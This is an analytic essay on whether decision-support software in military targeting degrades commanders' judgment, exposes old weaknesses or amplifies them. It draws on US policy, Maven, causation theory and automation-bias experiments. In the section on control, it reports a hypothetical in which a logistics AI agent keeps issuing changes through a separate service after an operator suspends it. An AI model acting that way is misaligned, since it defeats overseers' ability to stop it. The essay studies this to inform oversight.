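# Whether automation in command degrades human judgment or exposes weaknesses already there

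## Command, machine advice and the dispute over them

Automation in command is the use of software to do part of a military commander's decision-making work. The software sorts sensor data, identifies objects, proposes targets or drafts plans, and a person decides what to do with the result. Scholars and officers disagree about how this affects commanders' judgment, meaning their ability to weigh evidence, uncertainty and values when making a decision. Some argue that it erodes that ability, especially when decisions must be made quickly. Others argue that it mostly exposes existing problems such as poor training, bad data and weak checks.

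### Who decides, and who prepares the decision

A commander has the authority to give a force orders and is responsible for what it does. Subordinates carry out the orders. A staff works between them because, as a 2026 essay in the online defence journal War on the Rocks explains, no single person can absorb everything a decision depends on. Intelligence and the state of friendly forces and supplies change by the hour. Armies therefore divide the work among staff sections. Each keeps a "running estimate", a constantly revised assessment of its part of the situation, and uses it to tell the commander what is possible.

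In practice, according to the same essay, the US Army found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs show them raw data instead of conclusions. This finding concerns human staff work, so comparing a machine-aided headquarters with an idealized human one can mislead.

Commanders can delegate work more easily than responsibility. Under the American philosophy of "mission command", a commander states an intent and leaves subordinates to find the means. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, points out that a person who takes a post becomes answerable for it, whereas an AI agent (a language model with tools and memory that carries out multi-step tasks) does not. He concludes that the commander must own every authority and risk that the agent's work involves.

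Civilian institutions have comparable chains. A hospital consultant chooses a treatment from scans and laboratory results that other people prepared, and nurses carry it out. An airline captain relies on dispatchers, controllers and instruments. A welfare caseworker rules on a claim from a file that was mostly prepared beforehand. Evidence of mistakes can be harder to get in military cases, because a force that has destroyed a building may never learn who was inside, whereas a hospital usually learns in time whether a diagnosis was right.

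### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a lorry that parks every night beside a warehouse, and a radio intercept comes from the same spot. In the identification step, analysts compare the footage with older images and other signals and conclude that the lorry carries a missile launcher. A staff section then nominates the lorry by putting it on a list with its location, the supporting intelligence and a reason for striking it. Aircraft and munitions are limited, so the lorry has to be ranked against the other entries.

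Next, a military lawyer reviews whether the lorry is a lawful military objective and whether the expected civilian harm from a strike would be excessive compared with the military gain. Planners estimate that harm, known as collateral damage, from the weapon, the nearby buildings and the time of day. An officer with the necessary authority then approves, postpones or refuses the strike, and a crew carries out the order. The details differ between forces, and urgent targets go through the same stages much faster.

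Decision-support systems can be used at nearly every one of these stages. This software gathers data and offers a person an identification, a ranking or a recommendation, which the person may accept or reject. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems back to the 1970s, when developers wrote intricate decision trees by hand. Developers now train the systems on large volumes of data. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles in live video, other models search intercepted calls and radio traffic, and language models draft the briefing. In Palantir's MetaConstellation software, users can also set rules that trigger automatic alerts, and these rules may determine what an analyst looks at later.

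Under the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), software can do much of the work of engaging a target while a person still formally chooses it. The department calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The weapon stays in that category even when that selection is the operator's only act and automation acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to the operator, ranks the selected ones and times the shot.

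By then much of the outcome may already be fixed. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that decisions are the output of a process, so a system used within that process shapes them. Its main example is the "decision point", a moment in an operation for which staff list the commander's options in advance. If software determines whether that moment has arrived, it influences when the commander decides as well as what the commander sees.

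In a hypothetical case, software scans 5,000 vehicles in a day and flags 40 as possible launchers. The staff nominates 12 of those, and the commander refuses 2. The commander judges only 12 vehicles. The software's threshold excludes 4,960 vehicles that nobody examines, including any real launchers among them, and the order in which the 40 appear on the screen probably affects which 12 the staff nominates.

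Human staffs also filter information. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts commonly spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video before the US military automated part of the work. A tired analyst also decides what the commander never sees. So software's early influence on decisions does not show that it makes them worse, though a fault in one widely used filter will recur wherever it is used, while one analyst's lapse usually stays local.

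The machine may even do the preparatory work better. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, described in War on the Rocks, an AI system drew up courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were rated viable. But the vendor had cleaned the data beforehand, the trial lasted only two weeks, and "viable" meant that a plan could work with the fuel and forces available, which is a lower standard than being wise. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

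### In the loop, or watching it

A "human in the loop" must approve an action before it happens. A human supervisor watches a machine that acts by itself, and can step in to stop it. If the person does nothing, a strike goes ahead only under the supervisory arrangement.

The US Department of Defense defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further input, but that lets operators stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Such weapons suit the defence of a ship or base against missiles that arrive too fast or in too great a number for people to handle one by one. When the weapons are used for this kind of defence against objects rather than people, the department exempts them from the special review that most other autonomous weapons must pass. In that review, three senior officials must approve a weapon before development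 and three must approve it before fielding.

The general rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept that wording when it revised the directive in 2023, as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". According to a 2021 Congressional Research Service report that E-International Relations cites, the department left the term undefined deliberately, so that it could adapt the standard to the weapon and the situation. The policy also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as another article in War on the Rocks stresses. The same article objects to talk of "loops" because it suggests a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. Nobody supervises a homing missile in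 its last seconds, so the judgment that counts comes before launch.

For decision support, the directive's more important limit is that it covers only weapon systems. On a plain reading, its rule on weapon design does not apply to software that only recommends a lorry as a target to a staff officer. The department's ethical principles for AI do apply, but they impose a looser duty, requiring personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with any AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes to close the gap by counting software as a weapon system in its own right if it fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

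In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards. That month a Senate committee endorsed a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

US targeting doctrine is moving towards human supervision of AI. Bloomberg News reviewed an unpublished revision of the US targeting manual, approved in April 2026, and reported on it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV. The manual describes current practice as human in the loop and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against over-reliance on AI output and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use.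 A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Christopher Eubank, the commander of Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that people still check all the work of the command's AI agents, and that his staff decide week by week which tasks to let the agents do alone (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026).

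### How far the tools have spread

The best-known American system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video. According to Stanley, engineers soon learned that good image recognition helped little while analysts still had to switch between eight unconnected screens and paste results into slides. The current Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir's software, therefore combines data feeds, maps and targeting workflows in one display. It had more than 50,000 users by May 2026, and US forces have relied on it in that year's war with Iran.

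Before that war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people, according to earlier research by Emelia Probasco cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). They performed about as well as the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison spans two decades in which sensors and networks also improved, so Maven cannot explain the whole reduction in staff. It measures labour and output, not whether the 20 people caught as many mistakes as the 2,000 would have, which is the question in dispute.

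In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders within seconds. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published by the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), states that the network does not itself select or strike targets. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists predictive targeting among the network's first uses and describes the human role as supervisory.

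GenAI.mil, which gives the department's workforce access to commercial language models, is much larger and mostly more mundane. Nichols puts it at 1.5 million users within six months. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that it began with Google's Gemini and that the department added Grok and ChatGPT in August. Most users will never nominate a target, but Stanley mentions agents on the platform that give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, which is close to the work of legal review. In May he counted 1.2 million users and a little over 30,000 people who had received training through the programme, or about one for every forty users.

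Other armed forces have adopted similar systems. Kahn and colleagues list Gospel and Lavender, which Israel used to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine's Delta, Kropyva and GisArta, which pool battlefield sensor data and suggest actions.

### The two positions

The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo are among those who warn that decision-support systems, when badly introduced, can turn operators into passive recipients of a machine's output. They would still press "approve", but they would search less, doubt less and miss errors they would once have caught. The degradation claim is that the machine makes people's judgment worse.

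Kahn and colleagues take the other side. They write that people worried about judgment often blame the software for what is "more accurately a reflection of human error", and they treat over-reliance on machines as primarily a problem of human factors and training. They make an exception for organisations that tell operators in their procedures to follow recommendations uncritically. Their view is close to the exposure claim, that the machine only reveals a weakness that already existed.

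The remedy depends on whether automation degrades judgment or exposes existing weaknesses. If it degrades judgment, the military should limit the machine by keeping it out of target nomination, slowing it down, or making analysts reach a view before they see its recommendation. If it exposes existing weaknesses, the organisation needs to train officers, correct stale databases and give reviewers the time and standing to refuse. An army that restricts its software but keeps an outdated target file will still strike the wrong building. Retraining officers may achieve little if the tool itself stops them from checking its recommendations. Requiring another signature may not help in either case. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,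 critics warn*).

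## What it means to degrade judgment or to expose a weakness

Anyone who claims that a machine has damaged a commander's judgment is comparing the decision the commander made with the one the same commander would have made without the machine, which nobody can observe. Philosophers call a statement about what would have happened a counterfactual. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on such comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he held that a cause must make "a difference from what would have happened without it". Here, the baseline is how well the same people or organisation decided, or would have decided, without the machine.

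The degradation claim is that the machine makes people judge worse than they would have without it. The exposure claim is that they would have judged just as badly without the machine, which only makes an older weakness visible. Both camps tend to overlook a third possibility, the amplification claim, which is that the weakness is old but the machine makes its effects larger, faster or harder to catch.

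Imagine a headquarters whose officers approve targets without reading the caveats that analysts attach to intelligence files. If the officers used to read the caveats and stopped when software began showing them a confidence score, the software degraded their judgment. If they never read them, and someone now discovers this from the software's log, the software exposed a weakness. If they never read them and the software now sends them ten times as many files, it amplified that weakness. Degradation and amplification can both happen in the same headquarters.

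"Without the machine" can also mean several things. Some philosophers, among them Jonathan Schaffer, therefore treat every causal claim as a contrast, in which one event rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. In a standard example, Suzy, who is allergic to coconut, steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill. She fell ill because she stole the cake rather than leaving the shop empty-handed, but not because she stole it rather than paying for it.

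The US Army's 20-person Maven cell, for instance, can be compared with at least two baselines. The software looks like a clear gain over twenty people working without it, who could hardly have kept up, but it may be a gain or a loss compared with the far larger cell of 2003. The most useful baseline is what the organisation would have done without the software, which may have been to strike fewer targets.

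### Three ways for judgment to get worse

People may make worse decisions while they are using the machine. For example, an officer might study the imagery for ten seconds instead of a minute when she has a recommendation on her screen, then go back to a minute when it is switched off. The baseline is how she would judge the same file on the same day without a recommendation.

Skill decay takes longer. An analyst who has spent five years confirming the software's identifications may no longer be able to pick out a missile launcher unaided. Switching the software off will reveal this loss but won't restore her skill. The loss should be measured against how well she would perform now if she had spent those five years practicing without the software. Her test scores from five years ago are a rough substitute, since people also change for other reasons.

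A lieutenant who joins after the software arrives may never learn the skill it replaces. Measuring him before and after he uses the software will show no decline, because he had no skill to lose. The right comparison is with a similar lieutenant who trained without it, but if the whole force adopts the software at once, there will soon be no such person to test. His daily decisions may still look excellent, because the software compensates for the skill he lacks.

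### Judging well and acting too late

Control is an accountable person's power to change or stop what happens in the time available. It can fail while judgment stays intact. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives the hypothetical example of a military logistics system. An operator discovers unreliable data and rightly suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen acknowledges her order, but a software agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

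The article proposes timing the whole response: detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the order and confirming that it worked. Suppose those steps take 20, 15, 20 and 10 seconds, and the harm becomes irreversible after 50. The officer's order would arrive 5 seconds late however good her reasoning is. An officer can also have control and judge badly, for example by approving the wrong building with an hour to spare and a working stop button.

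Critics of military AI often treat the loss of judgment and the loss of control as one problem. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, blames automation bias, short decision windows and the speed gap between machines and people for turning supervision into rubber-stamping. Automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, is a fault of judgment, while the speed gap is a problem of control. A short decision window can cause either. If hurrying makes an officer worse at telling good targets from bad, her judgment has suffered. If she reaches the right answer after the missile has landed, she has lost control but her judgment is unharmed.

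The same group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* describes an officer who authorises a strike but is a human in the loop "in name only". Better training might help her if she trusts the screen too much, but it will not help if nobody could have checked the target in the time she had.

An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, disputes the common assumption that people and machines together must outperform either alone. It argues that the quality of a decision depends on its context as well as on the person making it, and that fast AI-enabled targeting creates contexts poorly suited to direct human control. An able officer can therefore perform badly in such a system without having become less able.

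People can also exercise control before a weapon is used. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes control over a weapon's parameters, control over the environment where a force uses it, and control through interaction during use. People can set limits on parameters and environment in advance, so the judgment that needs examining may be that of the officer who set those limits a month earlier.

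### The argument for degradation

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Decisions come out of a process, and a machine placed in that process changes what reaches the person who decides.
2. People who receive a machine's recommendation search less and doubt less than they would have otherwise.
3. The effort they save would have caught mistakes, and nothing the machine supplies makes up for it.
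4. Requiring a person to approve the result does not restore the lost scrutiny.

Few people dispute that the machine changes the decision-making process, a point made in E-International Relations. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system". But a changed process may be a better one, so the change alone does not show that automation degrades judgment.

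The argument that automation degrades judgment depends mostly on the claim that people search and doubt less when they use it. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) criticizes legal and ethical scholars for often assuming this without evidence and overlooking algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. He thinks people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, and an experiment he ran with two colleagues found no automation bias in decisions about strikes. One experiment cannot rule out the bias in a real headquarters, but it does show that supporters of the degradation claim have to demonstrate the bias in the setting they are discussing.

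Even if people search less, their judgment may not suffer. An officer who spends ten seconds on each of thirty obvious cases and half an hour on two doubtful ones may catch more mistakes than a colleague who spends two minutes on every case. Showing that judgment has degraded requires evidence that people stop checking where checking would have helped.

The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* treats agency, the capacity to decide and act, as distributed between people and AI when they work together, and holds that no one can understand it by considering the two in isolation. If that is right, an investigator cannot assess an officer's judgment separately from the software while she is using it. Researchers can still compare the same staff with and without the software, and they need no theory of where the officer's contribution ends and the software's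 begins. But they cannot precisely divide the credit or blame for a single decision between the two.

### The argument for exposure

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. Commanders and their staffs had weaknesses before anyone gave them software.
2. A given bad decision came from one of those weaknesses.
3. The same people would have made that decision, or an equally bad one, without the software.

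It follows that the software did no more than make the weakness visible.

Commanders clearly had weaknesses before automation. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists limited cognition, preconceptions, biases and fatigue among the flaws of even well-chosen commanders. This is compatible with all three claims. Concluding that the software is not to blame also requires a premise about what commanders would have done without it.

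Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and others attribute the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 to human error. On their account, the people who compile target lists missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make that error. If his sources are right, the error began with people, but that does not establish whether it would have killed anyone under a slower process. Albergotti also worries that reviewers may not keep up with faster targeting and that automation could "make deadly errors at scale". His article therefore makes an exposure claim about the origin of one error and an amplification claim about what automation may do to errors in general.

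### What "merely" assumes

A weakness can be old and do no harm until a machine is added. For example, a wrong entry in a target file may do no harm for twenty years because nobody has the staff to plan a strike on it. People who say that a machine merely revealed such a weakness are treating the weakness as the cause of the harm and assuming that the machine played no part in it.

Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, discusses an example from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. Neither the ulcer nor the parsnips alone would have made him ill. His wife blames the parsnips because she is used to the ulcer and notices the unusual meal. His doctor blames the ulcer because most other people eat parsnips safely. In the same way, an officer who has worked in one headquarters for years will blame the new software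 for a bad decision, while an inspector who has seen the software work well elsewhere will blame the headquarters.

Hart and Honoré proposed that people treat deliberate human acts and departures from the normal course of events as causes, and everything else as mere conditions. People don't usually blame oxygen for a house fire, but they might blame it for a fire in a laboratory designed to exclude it. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers (2018) defends a refined version of this theory with evidence from experimental psychology. He also notes Hart and Honoré's remark that what counts as normal is often a product of habit or convention.

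This means that once every headquarters uses military software, people will probably stop naming it as a cause and name the tired reviewer instead, even if removing the software would make the same difference as before. John Stuart Mill thought the real cause was the whole set of conditions, and that philosophers had no right to single out one of them.

Lipton offers a better criterion, which is whether the harm was more likely with the factor than without it. Abnormality cannot be what matters, because the parsnips would explain the indigestion even if the man ate them at every meal. For example, a driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed and then collides with a lorry. Had he not been speeding earlier, he would have reached the junction at another moment and missed the lorry. But his earlier speeding did not make a collision more likely, so Lipton does not count it as a cause.

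Lipton's criterion matters for arguments about tempo, the rate at which decisions must be made. Suppose software brings a strike forward by an hour, and it kills people on a bus that happens to be passing. An hour later, the road would have been empty. By this criterion, the faster schedule did not cause the deaths unless it also left no time to check the road. Critics who blame speed need to show that it made such accidents more likely.

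Lewis treated chance similarly. If someone turns up a dial that makes a bomb much more likely to explode, and the bomb explodes, turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. A machine that raises the rate of mistakes can be a cause of a particular mistake in this sense, even when nobody can prove that the mistake depended on it.

Under the "thin-skulled man" rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a defendant is liable even for harm that would not have occurred without the victim's freakishly abnormal condition, as long as that condition existed beforehand. Where several factors are each necessary for the harm and only together sufficient, the law commonly holds each wrongdoer fully liable. By analogy, people who give powerful software to a badly trained staff cannot excuse themselves by pointing to the bad training.

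In Anglo-American law, a later human act, such as the officer's approval of the strike, breaks the causal chain between the software and the harm only under strict conditions. One is that the later person was highly culpable, usually because they acted intentionally but sometimes because they acted recklessly. A merely careless officer would not meet that condition. These rules concern responsibility, though, and a person may be responsible for adding a factor that changed very little.

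Software can cause a harm that would have happened without it. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire only because he sees the first shoot. The first assassin killed the dictator, even though the dictator would have died anyway. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Similarly, if a slower human staff would have struck the same wrong building a week later, the strike that happened still came through the software, but removing the software would have given the occupants only one more week. A court assigning blame will care about how the harm came about, while a defence ministry deciding whether to keep the software should care more about how much difference it makes.

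### Ten nominations or a hundred

A staff receives 10 target nominations a day, of which 2 are wrong. It catches half the wrong ones and approves all the right ones, so it approves 9 targets, 1 of them wrong. With a machine, the staff receives 100 nominations, of which 10 are wrong. It still catches half the wrong ones, so it approves 95 targets, 5 of them wrong. In a third version, the staff has the same machine but catches only 30 percent of the wrong nominations.

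| | Nominations | Wrong nominations | Wrong ones caught | Targets approved | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 10 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Machine, same scrutiny | 100 | 10 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Machine, weaker scrutiny | 100 | 10 | 3 | 97 | 7 | 7% |

In the version with unchanged scrutiny, judgment is as good as before because the staff catches the same share of bad nominations and refuses no good ones. The share of approvals that are wrong falls by more than half, so the force could truthfully report that its targeting had become more accurate. But if it strikes every target it approves, it makes five times as many wrong strikes.

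When scrutiny weakens, there are 7 wrong approvals. One comes from the old weakness alone, 4 from volume, and 2 from the decline in scrutiny. Even so, only 7 percent of approvals are wrong, down from 11 percent before the machine, so the error rate can fall even when judgment has been damaged.

In the table, wrong approvals equal *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of nominations, *e* is the share of them that are wrong, and *c* is the share of wrong ones that the staff catches. The "4 from volume" is a net figure. Ten times as many nominations of the old quality would have produced 10 wrong approvals, but the machine's greater accuracy halves that to 5, which is 4 more than the original 1.

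The figure for scrutiny also depends on which change is calculated first. At the old volume, a fall in the catch rate from 50 to 30 percent would have added only 0.4 wrong approvals a day (2 × 0.7 = 1.4, instead of 1). At the new volume, it adds 2. Most of the damage from weaker scrutiny therefore comes from its combination with higher volume, and we cannot attribute that part to either one alone, just as we cannot with the ulcer and the parsnips.

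A defender of the exposure claim can fairly object that the machine produced 100 nominations but nobody had to strike 95 targets. As Shereshevsky notes, the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and armies have often held back, sometimes because they lacked the capacity to hit everything. He argues that software removes that practical limit, so destruction can grow even if every target is lawful. He considers it an open question whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such systems. If they would just work their human analysts harder, the baseline in the table is too low and the machine's share of the harm is smaller than 4.

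### Four tests

The claims differ about what would happen without the machine, so researchers have to find or create conditions close to those without it. They can do this in four practical ways, and the results should differ depending on which claim is true.

| Test | Degradation | Exposure | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare people with and without the aid | They catch a smaller share of errors with it | They catch the same share, and no more errors get through | They catch the same share, but more errors get through as volume rises |
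| Compare machine advice with identical human advice | People check the machine's advice less | People check both equally | People check both equally |
| Compare strong and weak organisations using similar machines | Both judge worse than they did before | Each does as well or as badly as before | Harm grows mostly in the weak ones |
| Remove the aid and measure again | Scrutiny recovers, unless skills have decayed or never formed | Nothing changes | The share caught stays the same, but harm falls with volume |

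Comparing people with and without the aid is the most direct test, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose an officer working alone decides 80 of 100 cases correctly, and the machine gives the right answer in 90. If she follows it every time, she gets 90 right. But she gets none of the 10 cases where the machine is wrong, when she would have gotten about 8 of them right alone. A researcher who looks only at those 10 cases will report a collapse, even though the officer makes better decisions overall. One who looks only at the total will miss that she isn't using her ability to tell good advice from bad. Researchers should report both results, because the force will need that ability when the machine fails.

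The errors must also be the same in both conditions. Software may display a ten-year-old record in the same format as yesterday's, so that an equally careful officer fails to notice its age. That would be amplification, since the error has become harder to catch, but it would look like degradation in an experiment that didn't control for this difference.

Comparing machine advice with identical human advice tests whether it matters that the adviser is a machine. If officers defer equally to a machine and to a confident colleague, it made no difference that the adviser was a machine, just as it made no difference to Suzy's illness that she stole the cake rather than bought it. That result would count against a special human weakness for machines. But receiving any advice at all might still have weakened the officers' judgment, so a headquarters that never had an adviser could be worse off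 for acquiring one. The same limit applies to Shereshevsky's experiment, in which participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than from software.

Researchers rarely get to choose which organisations receive an automated system. A well-run force may also buy better software, introduce it more slowly and train people longer. To separate these effects, researchers need to know how each organisation performed before the system was introduced. The degradation claim gains support if strong and weak organisations both decline from their own starting points, while the exposure claim gains support if the weak ones were always worse by the same margin.

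Of the four tests, only removing the aid can reveal skill decay. If an officer returns at once to her old standard, she was only relying on the aid. If she stays below that standard, she has probably lost some skill, provided that somebody measured the standard beforehand and the test gives her a little time to readjust. For recruits who never worked unaided, researchers need a comparison group that trained without the software. The Eurasia Review article recommends that operators practise carrying on essential functions without AI, so that a force is able to switch it off. Scoring those exercises would also provide evidence for this test.

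### Why accident reports seldom settle the matter

Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards. They can often establish what each person saw and did, and which file entry was wrong. They seldom know how often the same staff made the same mistake before the software arrived, or how often the software now catches that mistake.

Officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased investigation into the Minab school strike named outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. A supporter of the exposure claim can point to the outdated intelligence, a supporter of the degradation claim to the heavy reliance on AI, and a supporter of the amplification claim to the compressed timelines. The list can't help us choose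 between these claims unless investigators can say whether the strike would have gone ahead without one of the factors.

Investigators who examined the 7 wrong strikes from the worked example would find in each file an officer who approved a bad nomination. The files would not show that 1 strike came from the old weakness, 4 from volume and 2 from weaker scrutiny. The investigation would probably not include the 3 bad nominations that the staff caught, so the investigators could not calculate the catch rate.

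An accident report can still rule out the possibility that software degraded the review of a target, if the logs show that software never handled the target or influenced its review. Investigators could also build a small baseline by giving the original file to officers who have not seen it, some with the software and some without. They would have to hide the file among ordinary ones, because officers who know it contains a famous mistake will find the mistake.

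Albergotti compares the debate with the one over self-driving cars, where single crashes attract attention although human drivers crash too. Researchers can count crashes per mile for both self-driving cars and human drivers. Strikes are harder to measure this way, partly because a force may never learn whom it hit. The essay *AI at War* cites Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of CSIS, who argue that the US Department of Defense has no systematic framework for benchmarking AI, and adds that existing tools suit commercial uses better than the uncertainty of war. If a force did not record how many bad nominations its staff caught before it adopted the software, that number will be very hard to reconstruct later.

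## When people follow machine advice and when they ignore it

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran experiments with a simulated cockpit. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions, while others had only the gauges. People with the computer missed events that it failed to flag, although the gauges showed what was happening. Some also followed its recommendations when these contradicted the gauges and their training. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) that participants who had only the gauges did better at monitoring.

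Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst never looks at a real missile launcher that the software passed over. An error of commission is acting on the machine's wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a milk lorry that the software labelled a launcher.

Researchers have since found automation bias outside aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and adds that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgment 26 percent more likely.

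The term "algorithm aversion" came later, from a 2015 paper in which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it forecast better than a person. Logg (2019) points out that others have cited this paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it concerned only the effect of seeing one err. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), the same three researchers found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

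The same officer can accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. An officer who refuses every recommendation never follows a wrong one, but she judges no better than a colleague who approves them all. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, therefore uses the stricter standard of whether people can "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act on the difference. Researchers can test this only when they know which advice was right.

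### Identifying aircraft at West Point

In one such test, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn had used to study the same task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

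Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder. In each round they gave a first answer within seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

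Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with machine advice, because participants could check that advice against a printed guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with machine advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

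The two rates for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 percent is a share of all 516 rounds, including those in which the machine was right. Those were probably about half the rounds, because the researchers randomized whether the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues kept only the rounds with wrong advice for their regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the two groups, and the rates roughly doubled. Wrong advice misled cadets about one time in twelve and civilians between one time in five and one in six.

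The figures for correct advice, which Kahn and colleagues present as strong evidence of algorithm aversion, are hard to interpret because the researchers counted every failure to switch as a rejection. Cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds. If 44 percent of these had machine advice, as in the experiment overall, that gives about 519, almost exactly the number analysed. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the machine's advice matched the cadet's answer. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, received the same answer from the machine and kept her own would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. We can therefore learn little from these figures about how often cadets turn down help they need.

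Cadets switched answers at nearly the same rate after machine advice (0.065) as after human advice (0.061), and the difference was not statistically significant. This is the most useful result for the dispute over degradation and exposure, because cadets who gave way to a mistaken machine would probably have given way to a mistaken colleague. That fits the exposure and amplification claims better than it fits a special weakness for machines. But every cadet who switched to a wrong answer had given the right one moments earlier, so in those rounds the advice made the decision worse.

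Cadets paid more attention to the adviser's reputation. They switched at a rate of 0.085 when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 0.046 when they described it as still undergoing testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and in real life a well-tested system should be more reliable. In the experiment, however, the description had no connection with whether the advice was correct, which the cadets could not have known. Their caution depended on what they were told about the machine, so a vendor's exaggerated assurance might have had the same effect.

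The design left out errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It also made everyone commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation, which is a known way to reduce over-reliance. An officer whose screen shows the machine's answer first lacks that protection, so over-reliance may have been less common at West Point than it would be in a headquarters with the same people.

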